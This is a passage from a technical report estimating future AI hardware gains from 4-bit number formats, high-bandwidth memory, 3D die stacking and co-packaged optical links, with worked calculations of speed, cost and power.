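These results make 4-bit training credible well beyond small experiments, but not yet at the frontier. Training Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP (counting six operations per active parameter per token), roughly 1/75 of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. Nvidia, which sells the 4-bit hardware, also ran or co-wrote every study in the table with a training run of a trillion tokens or more.

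### Operations that still need more bits

None of these large models was trained entirely in 4 bits. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, the last 16 of 108 layers stayed at higher precision, as did the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into numbers), the attention projections and several other parts. Nvidia's 2025 recipe also used BF16 or FP32 for normalisation, for softmax (which turns scores into probabilities) and for the multiplications inside attention.

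The master copy of the weights usually stays in FP32 because each training step changes a weight only slightly. Near 1, BF16 can represent numbers only in steps of about 0.008, so adding 0.0001 to a weight of 1 would have no effect. FP32's steps there are about 0.0000001.

Small experiments can make it look unnecessary to keep some linear layers in higher precision. Panferov and colleagues trained stably with every linear layer in NVFP4, but on at most 38 billion tokens. When Agrusa and colleagues put every linear layer of an 8-billion-parameter model in 4 bits, training diverged after 300 billion tokens. They also found that weaker training recipes often led early on, and that the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens.

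### How much faster training gets

Only the multiplications that run in 4 bits get faster. If they take a share s of the original running time and speed up by a factor k, the whole run speeds up by

1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

Conversion to 4 bits also takes time, because the chip has to find the scales and round the numbers. On a B200, Panferov and colleagues measured speedups over BF16 of up to 2.5 times for the layers of a 22-billion-parameter model, compared with a theoretical 4 times. Layers typical of models below 3 billion parameters did not run any faster.

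A complete training run gains still less. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that NVFP4 made training about 20% faster than BF16. By the formula, if the accelerated multiplications ran 2.5 to 4 times as fast, they had taken only 22–28% of the original running time. The run also used NVFP4 for only the first 4.5 trillion of its 6 trillion tokens. If the rest ran at BF16 speed, the whole run was only about 14% faster. Larger models should gain more because they spend more of their time on large matrix multiplications.

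A forecast should use 8 bits as its baseline, since Nvidia's 2025 report described FP8 training as widely adopted. Rubin's peak speed doubles from 8 to 4 bits. Suppose the main layers take 80% of the running time in FP8 and 85% of that work can move to 4 bits. Then s, the share of running time that speeds up, is 0.68, and the run becomes 1.52 times as fast. Allowing for 13% more tokens, the net gain is about 1.35-fold.

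A developer still using BF16 has more to gain on Rubin, but most of the gain comes from going from 16 bits to 8. With the same share of the running time, the speedup is 2.1-fold at 8 bits and 2.5-fold at 4 bits, before accounting for any extra tokens.

### Running models in 4 bits

Inference tolerates low-precision formats better than training because it involves no gradients or weight updates. It also benefits more directly, since a chip serving few users spends most of its time reading weights from memory, and shorter weights take less time to read. Nvidia claims up to five times as much throughput per Blackwell GPU with NVFP4 as with BF16, at the same speed per user.

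Much of the gain from lower precision is already in use. According to *Deep Dive into Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the released 4-bit version of Nemotron 3 Ultra averages 5.03 bits per number because some parts stay in FP8. Its weights take up about 346 gigabytes, compared with 1,100 in BF16. Moving those remaining parts to NVFP4, which uses 4.5 bits per number, would shrink the weights by only another 11%.

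Kumar and colleagues found that converting a model to lower precision after training increases its loss, and that this increase grows with the number of training tokens per parameter and exponentially as the number of bits falls. They suggest that a model trained on more data packs more information into each weight, so rounding destroys more of it. Companies often train small models on far more data than would be optimal for training alone, because small models are cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter. Rounding damages these models most, although training in low precision makes a model more robust to it.

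### Below 4 bits

Two halvings took accelerator arithmetic from 16 bits to 4, and only two more are possible before it reaches 1 bit. Nvidia's first data-centre GPU with 16-bit floating-point hardware came out in 2016 and its first with 4-bit floating-point hardware in 2024, an average of four years per halving. Even if that pace continued and every halving doubled performance, lower precision would raise performance by only 19% a year until 2032 and would add no further gains after that.

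NVFP4's block scales add half a bit per element, so a 2-bit element would take up 2.5 bits and a 1-bit element 1.5 bits. Going from 4-bit to 1-bit elements would therefore cut memory traffic threefold rather than fourfold. FP4 multiplication already needs only four one-bit products, so there is little left to remove from the multiplier.

The best-known models below 4 bits are Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 models. Each weight is −1, 0 or 1, which takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so multiplying a number by a weight means adding, subtracting or skipping that number. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) reports that a version trained on 2 trillion tokens beat StableLM-3B, a conventional model, on five benchmarks. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2-billion-parameter version trained on 4 trillion tokens was comparable to leading open models of similar size.

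Both results are about inference. The 2025 model still used BF16 master weights for training, and current accelerators have no arithmetic units for three-valued weights, so the main saving is in memory. Its training run took about 5 × 10²² FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. No developer is known to train or serve a frontier model with three-valued weights, although leading companies publish little about their number formats.

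*QuEST* (2025) trained models stably with both weights and activations in 1 bit, but found the best trade-off between accuracy and size at about 4 bits, slightly ahead of 3. That is well below the 7 to 8 bits Kumar and colleagues had estimated months earlier, so better methods could lower the optimum again. So far, though, the evidence doesn't support expecting a net gain from training below 4 bits.

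### Whether new formats can continue the gain

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that mixing precisions nearly doubles the measured rate of progress, and they doubt that number formats can keep getting shorter. Chipmakers' record of finding new formats counts against that doubt. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), a theoretical study, also offers some support for lower precision. It shows that rounding need not impose a minimum error if the model and the training run keep growing. But it also finds that rounding in some places changes how fast the error falls with more compute, so the penalty could grow with scale.

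The newest formats still use 4 bits per element. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) changes the format of the scale factor, and *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) tests another 4-bit format on Huawei's chips. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) extends 4-bit numbers to attention and to the optimiser, the part of the training program that updates the weights.

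Such work can still save money, as NVFP4 did by matching MXFP4 with about a quarter fewer tokens. But a better 4-bit format can at most remove the remaining accuracy penalty, and wider use of FP4 can at most speed up the operations still running at higher precision. Returns are already diminishing in places. Chmiel and colleagues found little benefit from blocks smaller than 16 numbers, and NVFP4 already uses one of the two best scale formats they tested. So Del Sozzo and colleagues are probably right about the trend, even if several useful improvements are still to come.

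### The gain that remains

For training, a reasonable estimate of the remaining one-time gain over today's 8-bit practice is 1.3-fold, with a range of 1.1 to 2. The low end is close to the net result from *Quartet*. The high end assumes that every operation moves to 4 bits with no conversion overhead or loss of accuracy. Spread over ten years, a 1.3-fold gain adds less than 3% a year, and a twofold gain adds 7%.

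The estimated remaining gain for inference is 1.5-fold over today's mostly 4-bit practice, with a range of 1.1 to 3.2. The central estimate assumes that weights account for half of memory traffic and fall to about 3 bits. This gives a 1.25-fold gain if nothing else changes and a 1.8-fold gain if the other half of the traffic is halved too. The low end comes from moving the remaining 8-bit weights to NVFP4. The high end, 5.03 ÷ 1.58, requires three-valued weights to perform as well as 4-bit ones and all other memory traffic to shrink by the same factor.

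These factors apply only to forecasts that start from the formats in use today. A forecast of training compute that counts FLOP/s at 4 bits already includes the doubling of peak speed, so it should instead subtract the accuracy penalty and the time spent on operations that need more bits.

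## Estimating gains from 3D stacking and faster memory

Denser transistors and shorter number formats raise a chip's peak speed, but the chip reaches that speed only if memory supplies data fast enough. Chipmakers can increase memory bandwidth by widening the connection between memory and processor, and eventually by stacking one on top of the other.

### The roofline model

The roofline model gives the highest speed a chip can reach on a particular task:

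attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte is the number of operations a task does for each byte it moves to or from memory. Nvidia's Rubin has a peak 8-bit speed of 17.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second, so it can do about 800 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the speed of tasks that do fewer operations per byte than that, and arithmetic speed limits the rest.

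Suppose that during training, one layer multiplies the inputs for 8,192 tokens by an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix of weights. This takes 2 × 8,192³, or 1.1 × 10¹², operations. With one-byte numbers, reading both matrices and writing the result moves 201 million bytes, so the multiplication takes about 5,500 operations per byte moved. The arithmetic takes 63 microseconds and the memory traffic takes 9. Because the two can overlap, doubling the memory bandwidth would save no time.

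Now suppose the chip is generating text for 32 users, one token each. It multiplies the same weights by only 32 vectors, which takes 4.3 × 10⁹ operations, but it still reads all 67 million bytes of weights, so it does about 64 operations per byte. Reading the weights takes 3.1 microseconds and the arithmetic takes a quarter of a microsecond, so the chip runs at 8% of its peak. Doubling the bandwidth would almost double the speed, but a higher peak FLOP/s would not change it.

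With about 400 users, reading the weights and doing the arithmetic would take equally long. But for each new token, the chip must also read that user's attention cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token. Users can't share their caches, so this memory traffic grows with batch size just as arithmetic does. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, therefore treat memory as the main obstacle to generating text, whereas arithmetic often limits how fast a prompt is processed.

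Training increasingly involves generating text. In reinforcement learning, a model generates large amounts of text and then learns from the best of it. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes inference as a huge part of this training, so faster memory can speed up some training too.

### How HBM works and why it is expensive

An HBM stack consists of several dies of DRAM, the ordinary main memory of computers, on top of a base die that communicates with the processor. Copper-filled holes through the silicon, called through-silicon vias, carry power and data between the layers. HBM gets its bandwidth from many wires, each running at moderate speed. Ma and Patterson list HBM4 at 2,048 data pins and 8 gigabits a second per pin, which gives 2 terabytes a second per stack. Rubin has eight stacks, so it needs about 10.7 gigabits a second per pin to reach its 22 terabytes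 a second.

The vias in an HBM die take up space that could hold memory cells. Patel and colleagues report that an ordinary DRAM die from SK Hynix stores 85% more bits per square millimetre than the company's HBM3 die.

Stacks with more dies are also more likely to fail. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, 92% of stacks with 8 DRAM dies work, compared with 89% of those with 12 and 85% of those with 16. Testing the dies beforehand helps only partly, because stacking can damage good dies and small misalignments add up from layer to layer. Bajarin also notes that memory dies that look healthy on their own can still produce a faulty stack.

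Further losses occur when the packaging company joins the memory to the processor. In its cost model of Nvidia's B200, Epoch AI assumes that 65–95% of packages pass their final test, and that the processor dies and memory in a failed package are lost. If 80% pass, the memory cost per working chip is 1.25 times the cost of one set of memory.

The base die has become more expensive as well. SK Hynix made its own base dies through HBM3E but has used TSMC's advanced logic process since HBM4, according to *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도* (권, 2026). *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026) reports a forecast that 8-die stacks will cost 10–20% more per gigabyte than 12-die stacks, because the cost of the base die is spread over fewer gigabytes. If all other costs are proportional to the number of DRAM dies, the base die accounts for roughly 20–40% of the price of a 12-die stack.

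### The effect of memory prices on performance per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of component spending by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while the share for processor dies stayed at 13–14%. HBM is a much smaller share of the selling price because Nvidia's margin is large. It accounts for 6.4% of the price of a Rubin rack, according to Bank of America figures relayed by Mujtaba.

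HBM was getting more expensive even before the current shortage. Ma and Patterson find that its price rose 1.35-fold from 2023 to 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. The price of ordinary DDR4 memory roughly halved between 2022 and 2025. Epoch AI reports that demand for HBM exceeded supply in early 2026 and prices spiked, but the largest increase is forecast for 2027. *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) reports TrendForce's forecast that the average price will rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit, or from about $13 to $30 per gigabyte. HBM4 is expected to cost $24–44 per gigabyte, less than the $53 Bernstein used to price the Rubin rack.

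One cause is that HBM competes with ordinary DRAM for factory space. It takes three to four times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM, so when ordinary DRAM becomes more profitable, memory makers want a higher price for HBM too.

The effect of higher HBM prices on buyers depends on how the chip designer sets its own price. If HBM is 63% of component cost and its price rises 2.2-fold, total component cost rises 1.77-fold, and a company that buys parts for its own accelerators gets about 43% less performance per dollar of components. Nvidia's customers would lose much less if Nvidia passed on only the extra cost. On a $60,000 Rubin, HBM at $24–44 per gigabyte instead of $16.60 would add $2,100–7,900 and lower performance per dollar by 3–12%. If Nvidia raised its price in proportion to its costs, its customers would lose nearly as much as the company that buys its own parts.

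TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) more dramatically estimates that DRAM and flash memory of all kinds will rise from 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 to 68% in 2027. It also forecasts that total spending will grow 50%, so spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9%. Those memory shares are hard to reconcile with Bernstein's figures for the Rubin rack, where memory and storage make up about 35% of the cost, because capital spending also includes buildings and power equipment.

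In response, designers are considering 8-die stacks instead of 12-die ones. At the prices 박 reports, an 8-die stack costs 20–27% less and holds a third less data, but it has the same number of pins and so can offer the same bandwidth. This improves performance per dollar for tasks that need bandwidth more than capacity.

TrendForce doesn't expect supply to catch up with demand before the end of 2027. The longer-term problem is that DRAM itself is improving slowly. Ma and Patterson note that the capacity of a DRAM die used to quadruple every three to six years, but the latest fourfold increase, from the 8-gigabit dies of 2014, is taking more than ten years. That means capacity is growing by less than 15% a year, compared with at least 26% before.

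### Four ways of putting dies together

Current accelerators use 2.5D packaging, which places the processor and HBM side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring. The memory has to sit at the edge of the processor, and connections to other chips already take up two of the four edges. Edge length therefore limits bandwidth, and doubling a die's area makes its edges only 1.4 times as long. 3D stacking avoids this limit by running connections through the whole face of the die.

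Hybrid bonding is the main technique for stacking one processor die on another. The manufacturer polishes copper pads on both dies until they are flat, then presses the dies together and heats them so that the copper fuses without solder bumps. The pads can then sit about 9 micrometres apart instead of 40, which allows roughly 20 times as many connections in the same area.

HBM stacks can also go on top of the processor, which in effect replaces the base die. Ma and Patterson estimate that this would cut the power needed for memory traffic by a factor of 2 to 3 at the same bandwidth, because the data travels a shorter distance. Custom designs with more connections could also raise the bandwidth.

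In monolithic 3D, the manufacturer builds a second layer of transistors directly on the first instead of bonding two finished dies. Connections between the layers can then be less than a micrometre apart. But making good silicon transistors normally takes temperatures high enough to ruin the wiring underneath. Flash memory already has hundreds of layers of cells grown on one wafer, but its cells are far slower than a processor's transistors.

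| Arrangement | Connections per mm² | Energy per bit moved | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side on an interposer | About 600 | 3 picojoules, including the memory | Mass production (H100, GB200, Rubin) |
| Logic on logic, hybrid bonding | About 12,000 | Under 0.1 picojoules for the link alone | Mass production for cache; GPU dies planned for 2028 |
| HBM on the processor | About 600 with solder bumps, more with hybrid bonding | 1–1.5 picojoules, including the memory | Simulations and research |
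| Monolithic 3D | Over 1 million | No production figure | Research for fast logic |

The 3 picojoules per bit come from Ma and Patterson's figure of 40 watts for an HBM4 stack that moves 1,638 gigabytes a second. At that energy per bit, using Rubin's full memory bandwidth takes about 540 watts, or 18% of each GPU's share of the rack's power.

Nvidia plans to move to stacked dies in 2028 with Feynman, the generation after Rubin. heise's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* (2026) reports that several GPU dies will sit on top of one another and that Nvidia will design its own control logic for the memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) also lists die stacking and custom HBM. Nvidia has published few details, and its chief executive did not mention stacking when he described the chip in March 2026, according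 to NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026). It is therefore too early to estimate Feynman's bandwidth or cost.

HBM makers' record with hybrid bonding suggests caution about dates. Patel and colleagues describe it as always due in the next generation. The industry postponed it from HBM4 to HBM4E and instead raised the allowed stack height from 720 to 775 micrometres, so that 16 dies would fit with ordinary bumps.

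### Heat

Stacked dies add their power together, but the surface that cools them does not grow. For a cooled surface,

power = h × area × (surface temperature − coolant temperature)

where h measures how well the cooling system removes heat. Ray, Karfakis and colleagues, in *Thermally-Aware System-Technology Co-Optimization for AI Systems*, apply this to a chip modelled on Nvidia's A100, which draws 400 watts over a package area of 1,500 mm². With h at 7 kilowatts per square metre per degree, the surface is 38 °C above the coolant. If the coolant is at 45 °C, the surface is at 83 °C.

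If the memory is stacked on top of the processor and heat can leave only through the processor's smaller area of 826 mm², the same 400 watts raise the surface 69 °C above the coolant, to 114 °C. A second processor die in the stack would nearly double the rise again.

Memory tolerates heat worse than logic does. A DRAM cell stores a bit as a small electric charge, which leaks faster when the cell is warm, so the chip has to refresh it more often. Ray and colleagues use a model in which HBM loses 9% of its bandwidth above 85 °C and 27% above 95 °C.

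Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025) reports that the Belgian research centre imec simulated four HBM stacks, each with twelve DRAM dies, on top of a GPU running a training workload. The GPU reached 141.7 °C, compared with 69.1 °C for a side-by-side design with the same cooling. Measures including merged memory stacks, cooling from both sides and a slower clock together brought the peak down to 70.8 °C.

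Halving the GPU's clock speed lowered the temperature from 120 °C to below 100 °C but made training steps take 28% longer. imec says the stacked package still delivers more performance per unit of package area than the side-by-side one, but package area accounts for very little of a data centre's spending compared with silicon, memory and power. The slower GPU does about a fifth less work for the same silicon, so the design could easily be worse per dollar for training. It might do better per watt, since a chip with a slower clock can also run at a lower voltage.

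Ray and colleagues found a more favourable result. In their simulations of training and inference, heat slowed 3D designs more than 2.5D ones, but the 3D designs were still faster overall. Putting the processor on top, next to the cooler, gained up to 3.7% over putting the memory there, and stronger cooling gained up to 12.5%. But they assumed that stacking quadruples the bandwidth, and they modelled a 400-watt chip whose HBM stacks draw 5 watts each. An HBM4 stack draws about 40 watts, and heise expects that Feynman could exceed 2,000 watts. Their training runs also processed one 1,024-token sequence at a time, which makes memory matter more than in a large run.

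Both studies are simulations. So far, manufacturers have mass-produced stacked dies mainly where one die is cache, which gives off little heat, as in AMD's Ryzen X3D processors. heise reports that no one has yet found a way to cool lower logic dies that works for mass production. Memory stacked on the processor therefore looks most promising for chips that generate text, because they need little arithmetic per byte and can run their processors slowly without losing much performance.

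### What stacking does not make cheaper

Stacking puts more transistors in a package, but the manufacturer still pays for every layer. Two stacked dies need as much processed wafer as two dies side by side, and a failed bond can ruin both. If a die costs $800 and 95% of bonds succeed, a working pair costs about $1,680 before bonding costs. Cost per transistor therefore rises slightly, and so does cost per peak FLOP/s.

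A designer can recover some of this by putting each kind of circuit on the cheapest suitable process. On-chip memory has barely shrunk since N5, so moving it and the analog circuits to an N5 die would save money. If they take up half the chip's area, and an N5 wafer costs $16,000 compared with $20,000 to $27,000 for N3, the silicon gets 10–20% cheaper. But logic dies are about 13% of component cost, so the total saving is at most 3%.

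The larger benefit is that a model can run on fewer chips. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.6 terabytes in NVFP4, so it takes six Rubins just to hold the weights. Two chips with a terabyte each could hold them with far less communication between chips. High-bandwidth flash, which the memory company SanDisk proposed, might provide that much memory more cheaply than extra HBM. Ma and Patterson list a stack with 512 gigabytes, about ten times as much as HBM4, at the same read bandwidth. Flash wears out with repeated writing and takes microseconds to respond, so it suits weights but not attention caches.

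### Gains to use in a forecast

Suppose a chip generating text spends 70% of its time reading memory, and stacking quadruples its memory bandwidth by the late 2030s. Generation then takes 0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 4 = 0.475 of the original time, so it is 2.1 times as fast. If the package costs 10% more, the gain per dollar is 1.9-fold, or 7% a year over ten years. This is close to the past growth in bandwidth per dollar of 7.8% a year.

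The price-performance gain could be as low as 1.1-fold if bandwidth only doubles, heat slows the remaining work by 28% and the package costs 20% more. It could be threefold if memory takes 90% of the time and stacking adds no cost.

The gain per watt depends on the energy used to move each bit. At 3 picojoules per bit, four times Rubin's bandwidth would take about 2,150 watts for memory traffic alone. If stacking cuts the energy per bit 2.5-fold, that traffic would take 860 watts, and a rack's power per GPU would rise by about 10%. If busier arithmetic units add a little more power, text generation per watt would improve about 1.8-fold.

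Training gains much less because most of its time goes to large matrix multiplications. If a quarter of the run is spent waiting for memory and that part becomes 2.1 times as fast, the whole run is 1.15 times as fast. A 10% increase in package cost would cancel most of that gain in price-performance. The low end of the estimate is no gain, because developers can keep buying side-by-side packages if stacking doesn't improve price-performance.

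| Gain over ten years | Low | Central | High | Central, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training per dollar | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 0.5% |
| Training per watt | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1% |
| Text generation per dollar | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3 | 7% |
| Text generation per watt | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3 | 6% |

The training gains come from using a higher share of peak performance, so they belong in that term of the compute identity, not in peak FLOP/s per dollar. None of the figures includes the recovery from the memory shortage, which would be a one-time gain for any forecast that starts from 2027 prices.

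## Estimating gains from optical links between chips

Training a large model takes thousands of chips, which can spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. Optical links carry more data over longer distances than copper, so they could reduce both this waiting and the cost of the network.

### Why large models need fast links

In data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and train it on different text, then average their gradients after every step. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each layer. Each chip computes a partial sum from its part of the weights, and the chips must add these sums together before the next layer can start. Because this happens at every layer, tensor parallelism only works well over very fast links. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many subnetworks for each token, create more traffic because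 each token must be sent to the chips that store its subnetworks.

Accelerators therefore have two networks. The scale-up network connects a group of chips closely enough to act as one large chip, and the slower scale-out network joins the groups. On Nvidia's GB300, each GPU can send 900 gigabytes a second to the other GPUs in its rack of 72, but 100 to other racks. The gap is wider on Google's TPU 8t. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* reports 19.2 terabits a second per chip inside a pod of up to 9,600 chips and 0.4 terabits outside it.

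*Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues, 2024) measured how much waiting for communication between chips slows training on up to 2,048 H100s. Going from 128 GPUs to 2,048 lowered the throughput of each GPU by 37% but its power draw only from 658 to 620 watts, so work per watt fell by a third. The test used a small model and a simple form of data parallelism, and splitting the model across chips recovered some of the loss.

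Only calculations are available for larger runs. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) estimates that data movement starts to lower utilisation significantly in three-month runs above about 10²⁸ FLOP. That is only twice the size of the largest run that the fivefold trend implies for late 2026.

### Why copper loses reach

An electrical signal weakens as it travels through copper, and does so faster at higher frequencies. Sending more bits through the same wire takes a higher frequency, so the cable has to be shorter. At 200 gigabits a second per lane, a cable without amplification reaches about one metre (Kohli and Teissier, 2026, *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter*). At 448 gigabits, the expected reach is only tens of centimetres (Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics*, a paper from the optics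 company Lightmatter).

Chips that restore the signal can extend the reach of copper cables, but they use extra power. More cables take up more space, and a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs already contains over 5,000 of them. A group of chips connected by copper therefore can't span much more than one or two racks.

### From pluggable modules to co-packaged optics

Most optical links in data centres use pluggable modules. The switch chip first merges many slow data lanes into a few fast ones. The signal then crosses 15–30 cm of circuitry to a module in the front panel. It can lose 22 decibels on the way, which leaves less than 1% of its power. A signal processor in the module reconstructs the data, and a modulator imprints it on a laser beam. At the other end of the fibre, a detector turns the light back into an electrical signal, and a second module cleans it up and passes it on.

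The signal processor accounts for about half of the module's power and 20–30% of its component cost, according to *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026). A linear pluggable module leaves out this processor, so the switch chip has to do more of the signal processing.

Co-packaged optics move the modulators and detectors into the switch chip's own package, in small units called optical engines. This shortens the electrical path to a few centimetres or less. The signal loses only about 4 decibels, so 40% of its power arrives, which makes the module's signal processor unnecessary. The lasers usually stay outside the package in replaceable units, because they are sensitive to heat and fail more often than other parts. They also have to be powerful, because 99% of their light never reaches the receiver, according to a calculation by Semiconductor Engineering.

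The energy figures below come from Kohli and Teissier and from Bernadskiy and colleagues, and include the circuits that drive the link.

| Link | Picojoules per bit | Reach | Cost per 1.6 terabits a second | Hours between failures, per 400-gigabit link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper cable | 5 | 1–2 m | No figure, but cheaper than optics | No figure |
| Pluggable module | 13.5–21 | Hundreds of metres or more | About $1,000 | 0.5–1 million |
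| Linear pluggable module | 10–13 | Hundreds of metres or more | No reliable figure | No figure |
| Co-packaged optics | 8–12 | Hundreds of metres or more | About $500 before the seller's margin | 2.6 million |
| Ayar Labs and Lightmatter (companies' figures) | 4.3–5 | Up to kilometres | No figure | No figure |

Meta's measurements suggest that 13.5 picojoules per bit is too low for a pluggable link. Its 800-gigabit modules drew about 15 watts, or 19 picojoules per bit, not counting the switch chip's circuits. The co-packaged equivalent drew 5.4 watts.

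Buyers may see little of the saving in component cost from co-packaged optics. Patel and colleagues estimate that a switch with 144 ports needs $72,000 of pluggable modules, or $35,000–40,000 of optical engines and lasers if the optics are co-packaged. But if the switch maker adds its usual margin of about 60%, the buyer pays $80,000–90,000 for the co-packaged parts.

The failure rates come from Meta's test of 15 Broadcom switches, which amounted to about 11 months of operation. In a cluster with 100,000 such links, a link would fail every 26 hours instead of every 5 to 10 hours. But a technician can easily replace a pluggable module, while a failed optical engine can disable a whole 64-port switch. Yi and Wilkerson (2026) argue in *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics* that extra cooling, lower yields and harder repairs can cancel the energy saved per bit.

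Spare engines can solve some of the yield problem. If a package needs 36 working engines and each attaches successfully 99% of the time, only 70% of packages work. But Sun describes Nvidia's Ethernet package as having one spare among the nine engines on each side. With those spares, 99% of packages work if a failed engine does no other damage.

### Products in 2026

Co-packaged optics have reached production in switches that connect racks. Nvidia's Quantum-X switch has 144 ports of 800 gigabits a second and 18 replaceable laser modules, and the cloud company Lambda has used it since June 2026 (Lockwood, *Spectrum-X Photonics*). By November, Lambda had connected more than 10,000 GB300-generation GPUs in Quebec. The companies call this the first large-scale deployment to run production AI work (Rojas, 2026, *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*).

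Nvidia's Ethernet version is also in full production, according to 张 in *英伟达CPO交换机全面量产，AI数据中心迈入“硅光时代”！*. Nvidia claims five times the network power efficiency of pluggable optics and ten times the time between failures. Broadcom's rival switch, Bailly, has eight optical engines of 6.4 terabits a second each, according to APNIC's *Co-Packaged Optics* (2025). Bailly was still shipping in limited numbers in mid-2026. TrendForce warns that the yield of optical engines and the supply of advanced packaging could hold back the market, according to Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*.

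Google uses optics differently, in circuit switches that redirect beams of light from one fibre to another without converting them into electrical signals. Tom's Hardware reports that the TPU 8i has copper links within groups of 32 chips and optical switches between 36 such groups. In a pod of 1,024 active chips, the longest route is 7 steps, compared with 16 in the older layout. On the training chip, the TPU 8t, the switches also reroute traffic around failures. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* sets a target of more than 97% productive computing time, but this covers the whole system, so we can infer little from it about the optics alone.

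Nvidia still uses copper inside the rack. Pluggable optical modules would have added 20 kilowatts to a 120-kilowatt GB200 rack. Huawei accepted that kind of extra power use to connect 384 accelerators optically. Patel and colleagues expect Nvidia to adopt co-packaged optics for its scale-up network with its 2028 Feynman chips, and Amazon to use Celestial AI's optical links with Trainium 4. Ayar Labs sells optical chiplets that sit beside a processor. Lightmatter also offers an optical layer that sits under the processor, so data can leave from anywhere on the chip instead of only its edges.

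### The most that cheaper networking can save

Suppose networking makes up a share s of a system's cost. If networking became free and nothing else changed, the same performance would cost 1 − s as much. Price-performance would therefore rise by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s)

According to a comment under *Slowdown After 2028*, an H100's server cost is $33,800, and networking in a 1,024-chip system adds $8,200 per chip, or 19.5% of the combined cost. Making the networking free would raise price-performance at most 1.24-fold. Patel and colleagues put networking's share at 15–18% for GB300 clusters, which would limit the gain to 1.18- to 1.22-fold. These shares exclude the scale-up links, which are included in the server price.

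The limit is tighter for power. Networking, excluding the scale-up links, uses about 9% of a GB300 cluster's power, so eliminating that use would raise performance per watt 1.10-fold. Bernadskiy and colleagues estimate that carrying 14.4 terabits a second over copper scale-up links takes 72 watts per GPU, about 3% of each GPU's share of the cluster's power. Including these links raises the limit to 1.14-fold.

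NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* claims a 3.5-fold improvement in power efficiency from replacing pluggable modules with co-packaged optics. But in a cluster of 200,000 GB300s, the pluggable modules would use only 17 of 435 megawatts, so a 3.5-fold reduction would save 12 megawatts, or 3% of the total.

Nvidia's own estimate is higher, at about 10% of the power an AI data centre uses for computing for network optics alone, according to Wccftech. The number and type of modules may be one reason for the difference. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive counted about six modules per GPU, according to Fierce Network. Six 30-watt modules would use 180 watts, or 8% of the GB300 cluster's power per GPU. Even if the share were 10%, optics that used no power would raise performance per watt only 1.11-fold.

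Patel and colleagues estimate that switching to co-packaged optics lowers total cluster cost by 3% and power by 2%. The savings rise to 7% and 4% if the new switches also let the operator remove a layer of the network. A network of L layers built from switches with k ports can connect up to

2 × (k ÷ 2)^L

Two layers of 128-port switches can connect 8,192 GPUs, and two layers of 512-port switches can connect 131,072, so a large cluster no longer needs a third layer.

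### The effect on chips' performance

The 1/(1 − s) bound assumes that the chips do the same amount of work with a better network. They still achieve a higher share of their peak performance, because they spend less time waiting. This matters more as chips get faster. Suppose a training run spends 10% of its time waiting for links, and the next chips do arithmetic four times as fast. With the same links, the run takes 0.9 ÷ 4 + 0.1 = 0.325 of the original time, so it is only 3.1 times as fast. Some of the benefit of optical links will therefore be to keep utilisation from falling.

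Connecting chips in larger groups can also raise throughput. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) modelled the training of a 480-billion-parameter model on 32,000 GPUs. Each GPU reached 87% of a reference throughput in groups of 32 and 68% in groups of 8, a 1.28-fold difference. With 8,000 GPUs, group size made little difference. Nvidia's racks already connect 72 GPUs with copper, so this gain doesn't require optical links, although larger runs might benefit from even larger groups.

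A larger group also loses more when one chip fails. If 0.1% of GPUs fail and each failure stops a group of 64, about 6% of the cluster becomes unavailable. Arfeen and colleagues propose letting the damaged group continue with fewer chips, which reduces the loss to 3% or less in their simulations.

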